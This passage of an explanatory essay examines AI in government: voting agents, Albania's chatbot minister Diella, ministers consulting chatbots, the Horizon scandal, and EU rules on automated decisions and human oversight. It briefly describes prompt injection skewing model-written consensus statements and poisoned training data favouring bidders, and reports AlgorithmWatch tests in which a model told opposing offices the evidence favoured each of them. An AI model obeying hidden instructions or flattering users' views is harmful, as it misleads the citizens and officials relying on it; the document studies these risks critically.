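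This objection is decisive against filling in votes for people who never asked for an agent. It is weaker when citizens choose an agent, can see how it plans to vote and can overrule it, because people also authorise representatives without approving each decision. But if an agent votes 500 times a year, its owner won't see most of the votes before they are cast. Like the Polish job-centre clerks, the owner would be formally able to override the system but would have little time to do so.

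Predictions also rely on people's past opinions. Suppose a town is voting on a bridge, and the estimated cost doubles in the last week. People who hear the news may change their minds, while agents trained on last year's answers could still vote for the bridge. The agents could prompt their owners for new answers, but each prompt takes up some of the time the agents were supposed to save. Someone who has stopped following politics because an agent handles it may also have no new opinion to give.

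### When many voters follow one adviser

Mistakes matter less in a large group if people make them independently. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, because the individual mistakes largely cancel out. This is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If all 1,001 voters follow one adviser that is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right 55% of the time.

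A much smaller number of followers is enough to do most of the damage. When the adviser is right, its followers make a correct majority almost certain. When it is wrong, the independent voters have to outvote them. If the adviser is right with probability q, the chance of a correct majority is therefore approximately

q + (1 − q) × Pr(at least 501 independent voters are right).

| Voters who follow the adviser | Independent voters | Majority right, if the adviser is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if the adviser is right 90% of the time |
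|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 51 | 950 | 97% | 99% |
| 101 | 900 | 71% | 94% |
| 201 | 800 | 55% | 90% |
| 1,001 | 0 | 55% | 90% |

Once a fifth of the voters follow the adviser, the votes of the other four-fifths have almost no effect on the result. The last column shows why this is hard to prevent. A voter who is right 55% of the time would be sensible to follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time, but if enough voters do so, the group makes more mistakes than before.

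Real electorates are less accurate than the one in the first row, because people share newspapers, parties and friends, and so share mistakes. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 independent voters will almost always be wrong, and even the adviser that is right 55% of the time would do much better. Many political questions have no right answer, but a skewed adviser can still move votes away from what people want. Gemini's extra AfD recommendations would have done this if voters had followed them.

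Gudiño-Rosero hopes that competition will limit this danger, since people can switch among hundreds of models. But competition helps only if the models make different mistakes. The Dutch authority tested chatbots from four companies, and the same two parties came out on top in most cases. Chatbots can also draw on the same bad sources. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites that AI had apparently helped to write, including one that listed a Georgia county in the wrong district.

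Shared software also gives attackers a single target. Gudiño-Rosero shows that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, can shift the consensus statements that models write from citizens' opinions. If millions of agents read the same bill, one hidden sentence could affect all of them.

Conventional questionnaires such as StemWijzer also have this problem, since every user responds to the same statements. It is milder because journalists and rival parties can recalculate the results and point out a mistake before polling day.

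Few voters now ask chatbots how to vote. If the 3% of American adults who wanted such suggestions all followed them, and the advice was as skewed as Gemini's was toward the AfD, about 0.3% of votes would shift. That could change the gap between two parties by about 0.6 percentage points, which would decide only a close race. But in a parliament of software agents, the same skew would affect every vote.

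## Albania's AI minister and governments that consult chatbots

Candidates who promised to let software make their decisions have lost badly, but a prime minister can give software a ministerial title without an election. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister and announced that it would take over public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. Fourteen months later, nobody had shown that Diella had decided the outcome of any tender.

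### A chatbot with a title

Diella, a chatbot whose name means "sun", went online in January 2025 as a guide to e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI. By September 2025, the Albanian government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carrying Diella's digital seal. The chatbot helped people find the right service, while the portal's older systems still produced the documents.

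In his announcement, Rama promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible, and every public fund 100% transparent", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

DW reports that the presidential decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member, but made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW adds that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment was constitutional, he avoided calling it a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025). Legally, then, Diella looks more like a project of the prime minister's than a member of his cabinet.

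On September 18 Rama had a video of the avatar played in parliament, in which it said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the government's programme passed with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted the ballot. Members could not have questioned the new minister, because its speech was a recording of a script somebody else had written.

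The software seems to have changed little after its promotion. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot, and Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, saw no public evidence that it could make decisions by itself. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report, however, reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations reportedly found in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. The basis for that finding is unclear if Diella had no part in those decisions.

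Romania had tried something similar in 2023 with Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion was staged. By early 2025 Ion's website had stopped responding.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 a special court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, suspect that officials at the agency rigged tenders for a criminal group. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports 19 suspect tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the contracts' value, and that members of the group threatened competitors until they withdrew their complaints.

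These are allegations, and by mid-August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. A former deputy prime minister has accused Rama of links to one of the businessmen in SPAK's case, but that claim is not part of the case, and Tirana Times had seen no evidence that proved it.

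The opposition had attacked Diella before the arrests. Gazmend Bardhi of the Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become law, according to India TV. Bardhi also called Diella a façade to hide theft. Fortune noted that the opposition did not explain how the government would use Diella to do this. The arrests do not show how either, but they weaken the idea that moving tenders from officials to software makes them safe, since officials at AKSHI control the software.

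Rama responded to the investigation by saying "we have to wait and see". The government can fairly point out that it did not stop the prosecutors. The *New York Times*, as reported by Alfapress, quotes an academic, Hoxhaj, who understood the scepticism but thought it counted in the government's favour that the accusations had come to light. Human investigators, not Diella, uncovered the alleged scheme.

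### Why governments want to automate tenders

Public contracts give officials discretion over large sums of money. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) records that SPAK indicted Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku in October 2025, alleging that she had manipulated the tender for a €190 million tunnel. Rama has said that it is hard to be fair "in a country of cousins", and software has no family ties. His government also wants to join the European Union by 2030, so it has to persuade outsiders as well as its own citizens that it awards contracts fairly. Porter found officials turning to calculation by rule in this kind of situation.

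Some tenders go wrong without any corruption. The Albanian Government attributes many of the failings it has seen to a lack of expertise, and it has moved tenders from ministries to a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator. Software that catches a missing certificate or a badly drafted requirement could help honest officials too.

The government's case is strongest on paperwork. An official who wants to exclude a company can claim that one of its documents is missing or out of date. The Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement* sets out a plan for Diella to collect each bidder's data directly from more than 40 public registers. If the registers are accurate, this would remove one of the easiest ways to cheat. It would also save companies a good deal of work.

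### How favouritism can survive the software

Someone still has to decide what the government wants to buy and how to compare the offers. Suppose two companies bid for a contract. North asks for €1 million and gets 60 out of 100 for quality, while South asks for €1.2 million and gets 90. The software calculates

score = w × 100 × (lowest price / price) + (1 − w) × quality,

where w is the weight given to price. If price counts for 70%, North wins by 88 points to 85. If it counts for 50%, South wins by 87 to 80. Both weights are defensible, and the software applies either one without favouritism. An official who knows roughly what the two companies will offer can therefore choose the winner by choosing w.

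A cruder method is to write a requirement that only one company can meet, so that even an honest evaluation can only select that company. Open Procurement Albania's *Blerje karburant për automjete Gazoil (Diesel 10 Ppm) për AKBN-në*, a page on a fuel tender run by the Central Purchasing Operator, describes a lack of competition as a warning sign, because tenders with a single competitor often have criteria and deadlines that obviously favour a particular company.

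Past corruption can also affect a model through its training data. A model trained on past awards learns to recognise the kind of company that used to win, including companies that won through rigged tenders. Inflated prices can carry over in the same way. Suppose a service is worth €1 million but the government has been paying €1.5 million for it. A model that sets price ceilings from past contracts will suggest about €1.5 million, and a bid of €1.4 million will look like a saving.

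Anyone with access to the system who can read the bids before the deadline can tell a favoured company how low to go. Kayser-Bril warns that someone could also alter the code, or plant misleading examples in the training data, to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. According to Tirana Times, AKSHI, which runs Diella, is an office under the prime minister's authority, so the people with access would answer to a politician whose government awards the contracts.

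Rama responds that every step will be auditable. That would be a protection if independent auditors could see the code, the data and a record of every change. They could then rerun an evaluation and check that the same bids produced the same winner. This would verify the calculation, but it would not reveal why an official set w at 50%.

An audit of the software would not have addressed the most serious allegations against the AKSHI group. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors accuse the suspects of using violence to make competitors withdraw appeals, and accuse some businessmen of sham participation in tenders. A program that ranks the bids it receives cannot detect that a better company didn't bid because someone had threatened its owner.

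### The model of November 2026

On November 17, 2026, Rama presented a new procurement model based on the Central Purchasing Operator. The Media and Information Agency published his speech in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, with an introduction saying that technology will support every stage but humans will still make the decisions. Rama said that Diella would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation, and that the government was now ready to start building the new electronic system. On the same day, Kokonozi (2026) of the public broadcaster reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

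Rama defended the existing system with figures that make an AI minister look less urgent. Tenders negotiated without a public notice fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Small and medium-sized firms won 93% of contracts.

The fall in direct negotiation is a real change that predates Diella. The other two figures are weaker evidence about corruption. If prosecutors are right about the sham bidders, a rigged tender can have several bids and look competitive. The 93% is a share of contracts rather than of spending, so a few large contracts could still account for most of the budget.

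The new model is decision support, at least on paper. But Rama has also said that a "very high percentage" of the process will not involve humans, while committees keep the final decision, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*. A committee member who receives a finished ranking will have little reason to overrule it. Choosing the second-placed company over the first is what a bribed official would do, and Albanian officials have recently seen colleagues arrested over tenders, so an honest member who spots a mistake may decide that it is safer to sign. Albania's committees could end up approving Diella's rankings almost every time, as the Polish job-centre clerks did with their computer's decisions.

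### Ministers who ask chatbots

Officials elsewhere have brought AI into government informally, by consulting chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher based in Sweden, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT".

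Kristersson's human advisers are also unelected, but they can be called to explain what they told the prime minister, and journalists can find out whom they used to work for. Outsiders know that he asks chatbots for second opinions only because he mentioned it. Asking for the opposite view is still a sensible precaution against one's own prejudices.

In April 2026 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which concentrates on Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told Die Zeit that he often spent one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He would ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, think about the answer, and repeat this four or five times. AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request for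 his official prompts. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

Both statements can be true only if the hour or two a day that the digital minister spends thinking is not official work. The reply shows that an information law can reveal little when a ministry can classify the use as private. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery's reply was overdue.

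The British government released seven of technology secretary Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts after a request from New Scientist. In them, he asked which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, among other things. The prompts don't suggest that ChatGPT was making the department's decisions. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious", so outsiders don't know whether the seven were typical.

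Chatbot use by ordinary officials probably matters more than use by ministers, because there are many more officials. Even a minister who never uses a chatbot may receive a briefing containing evidence that one selected. Redbox, a chatbot built for British civil servants, had over 6,000 users and received 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. The government was winding it down by October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments.

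### Two small tests

AlgorithmWatch also tested how language models respond to prompts that officials might write. In one test, a model had to answer two emails about AI regulation and state in each reply which side the evidence favoured. One email came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and told Merz's office that it favoured caution. It rated its confidence in both verdicts as "medium".

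AlgorithmWatch attributes this to switching the politician, but the emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, and the model may have responded to those instead of the names. Either way the result is bad, because the senders had asked what the evidence most strongly supported, and the evidence cannot favour both sides. An official who received only one of the answers could check every fact in it and still not notice the problem.

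In the other test, the model rated an argument for nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the foundation as an implausible author. That is a decent reason to doubt the attribution, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. A human reader might even be more impressed by an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

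These examples show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. AlgorithmWatch says that the tests were small and that similar changes to other prompts made no difference. It also had to guess what officials type. But official guidance often recommends adding context such as the name of the minister who will read the briefing, and in the first test, context of that kind coincided with opposite conclusions. Asking the same question several ways, as some guidance recommends, would have exposed both problems in a few minutes.

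The two emails suggest that officials, like voters who ask chatbots for advice, may get their own opinions back with supporting arguments. The tests do not show how often ministers follow a chatbot's advice when they should not.

### The threat of algocracy

So far the worry has been that software will give bad advice. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish philosopher John Danaher asks what would be wrong with it if the advice were good. "Algocracy" means government by algorithm. Danaher models the argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best:

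1. Some public decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on who makes them.
2. Algorithms may become better than people at finding the better decisions.
3. That gives governments a reason to hand decisions over to algorithms.
4. But legitimate decisions must also be open to the understanding and participation of the people they bind.
5. If people cannot follow how the algorithms work, better decisions will come at the cost of legitimacy.

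Danaher separates this problem from secrecy. A government can publish data it has hidden, but publication does not help if nobody can understand the process. He considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, for instance through human review or by improving people's abilities, but doubts that either would succeed unless we gave up other things we value.

Governments are already opaque to most citizens, but an investigation can recover officials' reasons for a decision. Few Albanians could explain how a ministry awarded a contract before Diella, and Robodebt's victims did not know about the legal advice against averaging. The Australian Royal Commission, however, could obtain that advice, question the people who had received it and work out why they went ahead. With a complex model, an inquiry might obtain every file and still find no reason that a person could assess. Asking the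 model for its reasons may not help, since AlgorithmWatch's test produced a plausible case for each of two opposite verdicts.

The reply does show that human decisions can be opaque too. The scoring formula for North and South is an algorithm that anyone can follow more easily than a committee's private discussion. Danaher's argument therefore applies to systems that people cannot understand, and a government can often choose a system that people can understand.

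Others would accept the loss of understanding if the results were good enough. Most people cannot explain how a vaccine works, but they are still right to get vaccinated. If an opaque system cut the cost of public contracts by a fifth, the savings could pay for hospitals, and it would be hard to argue that patients were better off with a process they could understand.

That reply is strong where outsiders can measure the result. Anyone can compare what a government pays for diesel with the market price, so diesel tenders could use software that nobody understands, much as a hand count can confirm the result of an opaque ballot scanner. With a tunnel, it may take ten years to find out whether the cheapest bid was a bargain, and nobody can compare the result with the tunnel that a losing company would have built. Complaints from losing bidders are among the few ways to discover a bad decision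 on such contracts, and bidders need to know the reasons for a decision in order to complain. Their ability to contest decisions therefore helps produce good outcomes, so a government cannot safely give it up in pursuit of better ones.

Albania has not reached the situation Danaher describes, because Diella has not yet been shown to handle any part of tendering better than officials do. Albanian procurement is still hard to understand for ordinary reasons, such as contracts being classified as state secrets and the government not having explained how its software will work.

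### Who answers for the decision

The first major lawsuit about Diella shows whom a plaintiff can try to hold responsible for a software minister. Anila Bisha, an actor, had licensed her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and says nobody told her they would be used for a minister. She is asking for €1 million. According to Shehu, the defendants are the Council of Ministers, Rama, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce the avatar. Bisha did not sue Diella, which has no money or legal personality. The government says the claim has no basis.

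A company that loses a tender would have a harder time holding anyone responsible. The committee might say that it followed the ranking, AKSHI that it only maintained the system, and the supplier of the language model that it never saw the bids. All three could be telling the truth, and each could blame another, as in the American citizenship checks. Rama is responsible for Diella's "functioning", but a prime minister cannot explain thousands of individual awards.

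Political responsibility has the same gap. A parliament can question a minister and force a resignation, which gives the next minister a reason to be careful, but switching off Diella would punish nobody. If Diella's title allowed Rama to blame the software for a corrupt contract, he would be less accountable than if he had appointed an incompetent human, because people would at least ask why he chose that person.

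The decree avoids the worst of this by naming Rama, and Diella's title does not replace him. For individual contracts, the government would also need to name an official who can see the evidence, has time to examine it, must give the losing bidder reasons beyond Diella's ranking, and can reverse the award.

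## Legal rules on trusting computers: the English presumption and European human oversight

When people go to court over a bad decision they blame on a computer, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. European Union law, by contrast, starts from the principle that computers should not make important decisions about people by themselves.

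### The English presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts now presume that the computer was working properly, but if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was not.

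The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the computer. The Law Commission also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entered wrongly. A bug that makes money seem to disappear from a shop's accounts does not fit this view well, because the result looks like theft.

### Horizon

Horizon was the accounting system in Post Office branches, many of which subpostmasters run as small businesses. The Post Office held subpostmasters liable for any shortfall that Horizon showed, and prosecuted many of them. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says more than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

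In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In one incident, a subpostmaster confirmed a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not close, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

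A subpostmaster in this position could see that the figures were wrong but not why. Defendants needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs and the records of known faults, and the Post Office, often the prosecutor, failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, so no jury in those cases considered whether the software was reliable.

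The presumption also relies on the wrong probability. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 2,000. It is right 99.95% of the time but still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 60, the software has caused half of the unexplained shortfalls. A jury that knows only that the computer nearly always works would be badly misled, because the shortfalls that reach court are not a random sample of the computer's results.

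Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. The rise might have been a warning that the new system, Horizon, was causing honest people to be accused. But it could also have meant that Horizon was exposing thefts missed under the old paper accounts, so anyone who already trusted the system could take the rise as proof that it worked.

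Automation bias explains only part of the scandal. Jurors who never saw the fault records had little evidence to ignore, and the law required them to presume that the computer was right. The Post Office and Fujitsu had evidence of faults, and withholding it from defendants would have been wrong under any rule about computers. In May 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing the convictions by statute.

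### Would the old rule have helped?

Section 69 would have given defence lawyers a reason to ask for Horizon's fault records in every case. But it was a weak test in practice. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being an expert, and the Post Office could have found such a witness.

The Post Office used an earlier accounting program, Capture, in the 1990s, when section 69 still required prosecutors to vouch for their computers. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture were unsafe. If the group is right, the requirement did not protect those defendants.

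The ministry asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested that any new rule should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The rule would also exclude breathalyser readings. This exclusion is hard to justify in principle, since a breathalyser calculates its result, but drink-driving cases are common. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* notes that the ministry also worried that having to prove every device worked could slow down cases.

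Critics of the presumption disagree about what should replace it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong from the start. Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has sought reform for years, wants experts to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. But the judge in the Horizon case saw no simple replacement.

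A disclosure rule would deal most directly with what went wrong. It could require prosecutors who rely on a program's output to hand over its fault records and change history whenever a defendant disputes the figures. It would not slow down the many undisputed cases. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and no bill seems to have followed.

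### Article 22 and the German credit score

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, or one to which the person has explicitly consented. National or EU law may also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so a government can often legalise its own system by passing a law. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible use of this exception.

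The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a machine produce a score and a person sign the decision, then saying that the machine decided nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided who got a loan.

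The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked. Scores that lenders rely on this heavily are therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

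The ruling gives more weight to a score's practical effect than to who has formal authority to decide, which could matter greatly to public agencies. A benefits office that buys a fraud score from a company and nearly always follows it looks much like OQ's bank. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an office that calculates the score itself, because the Court was worried that when two organisations are involved, neither would be held responsible.

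It is also hard to prove that somebody draws strongly on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes, the score changed only five decisions. A court that saw only the rate of agreement would overestimate the score's influence, as it would with the bail commissioners in Dane County.

Agencies could exploit this in the other direction by telling staff to override a score more often, to show that they did not draw strongly on it. This would improve an agency's legal position, but its decisions would get worse unless staff overrode the score in the right cases.

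The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a later draft from the member states dropped that change.

### Article 14 and the duty to know about automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems in which a human makes the decision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that governments use for benefits, policing, migration and justice.

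The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving oddly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
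- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which can do some of the worst harm with a wrong match.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce a duty to be aware of one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the article places too much of the burden on the companies that supply AI systems. A supplier can add a warning to the screen, but the agency using the system decides how many files each caseworker has to finish. The Act separately requires agencies to choose overseers with suitable training and authority, but a caseworker who has passed a test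 on automation bias could still approve scores without opening the files.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a law postponing it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits | December 2, 2027 |
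| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The reasons given were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A benefits office that already has a high-risk system could keep using it until 2030 without complying. The same law weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

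The AI Act would also not cover every program that can ruin someone's life. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and its successors might not count as AI under the Act.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, whose earlier experiments tested how lay people use risk scores, criticised such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they share the mistaken assumption that people can catch an algorithm's errors.

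If that assumption is false, Green argues, oversight rules can be worse than having no rules. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide who goes to jail may feel free to use it if a judge makes the final decision. The algorithm then influences thousands of decisions, the judge fails to correct it, and the public believes that somebody is checking. When something goes wrong, people are likely to blame the judge rather than whoever bought the software.

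Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. This would reverse the burden of proof, since agencies can currently assume that oversight works until a scandal shows otherwise. English courts similarly presume that a computer was working properly until there is evidence that it wasn't.

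The evidence supports part of Green's argument. Students in the flight simulator and radiologists reading mammograms often followed wrong advice. But Allegheny's call workers compensated for many wrong scores, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff were involved. People can catch errors under some conditions, so the better objection is that most laws do not require them.

### The Commission's own experiment

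The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the Centre published a full report in January 2025.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. These people spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 when invested, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how well each person would have done the job or repaid the loan.

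They used these results to train two kinds of program. The "generic" kind predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" kind left out gender and nationality. The generic programs strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Of the professionals, 460 worked without a program, 474 used a fair one and 477 used a generic one. Those with a generic program read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and their screen showed how much gender and nationality had counted for or against each applicant.

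The professionals followed the generic programs as often as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair programs reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to favour Germans and Italians to favour Italians, and some participants overrode the fair recommendations to suit their own preferences.

These results are awkward for Article 14. The participants could see that the generic program was using gender, and they had been told why that mattered, so they did not lack awareness. (American judges who get written warnings about risk scores under *State v. Loomis* may be in a similar position.)

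It is less clear that the participants showed automation bias. The generic programs were right about 91% of the time in the researchers' checks and the fair ones about 85%, although the team did not test them on separate data. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible therefore had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. In follow-up discussions with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A lesson on automation bias will not change the minds of people who knowingly accept discrimination because it pays. Their employer would have to tell them that avoiding discrimination comes first, and stop rewarding them for discriminating.

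The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, monitoring of results, and feedback to staff about their own decisions. An employer can see that an overseer has chosen men in 10 of 12 pairs of applicants, a pattern the overseer cannot detect when seeing one pair at a time.

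### Can better rules make oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight can point out that the AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy and data quality, and that Article 14 is partly meant to deal with the risks that remain. A reviewer who catches three errors in ten is still useful as a last check on a good system, although having one would be a poor reason to buy a bad system.

Human reviewers can also help by listening to people who object. In two of its three exceptions, Article 22 guarantees people the right to reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. The reviewer does not have to find the error alone, because the claimant can bring the employer's letter. This protection is much more promising than routine monitoring, but it does not help people who never learn about the decision or do not know how to object.

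Better design can improve routine checks too. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a review of research on AI in government, discusses designs that force users to pay attention, like those Buçinca and colleagues tested. Users tend to dislike these designs, so an agency that chooses software based on staff preferences may choose the wrong product.

Zerilli and colleagues also recommend dividing the work between people and software according to what each does best. Where software is clearly better at a task, they would stop people from interfering with its output. Article 14 instead requires that the overseer always be able to override the system. Most overrides of a score that is almost always right will probably be mistakes, but the few people who are scored wrongly need somebody with the power to correct it. One compromise would be to let caseworkers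 overrule a very accurate system only when they can identify evidence that it did not have.

Another common proposal is to require written reasons. Polish job centres required them only when staff overrode the algorithm, which made it easier to agree with it. A better rule would require a reason for every decision, and the reason would have to mention something in the file other than the score. A caseworker can't do that honestly without opening the file. Some would paste in the same sentence every time, so a supervisor would need to check a sample of the reasons against the files.

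Green's demand for proof before use is the hardest to satisfy and probably the most valuable. An agency could test its staff by mixing 100 invented files into their work, each with a wrong score and a document showing that the score is wrong. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Catching 90 of the 100 errors would be good evidence that oversight works for errors of that kind, but if staff caught only 20, the agency should not tell the public that a human checks every decision. The test would cost far less than a welfare scandal, but it would be valid only if staff worked at their normal speed and didn't know which files were invented.

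### How a reviewer can lower a system's risk class

A human reviewer can also affect which rules apply to a system. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The precautions include assessing a system's effects on people's rights, training its users and letting people appeal, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026).

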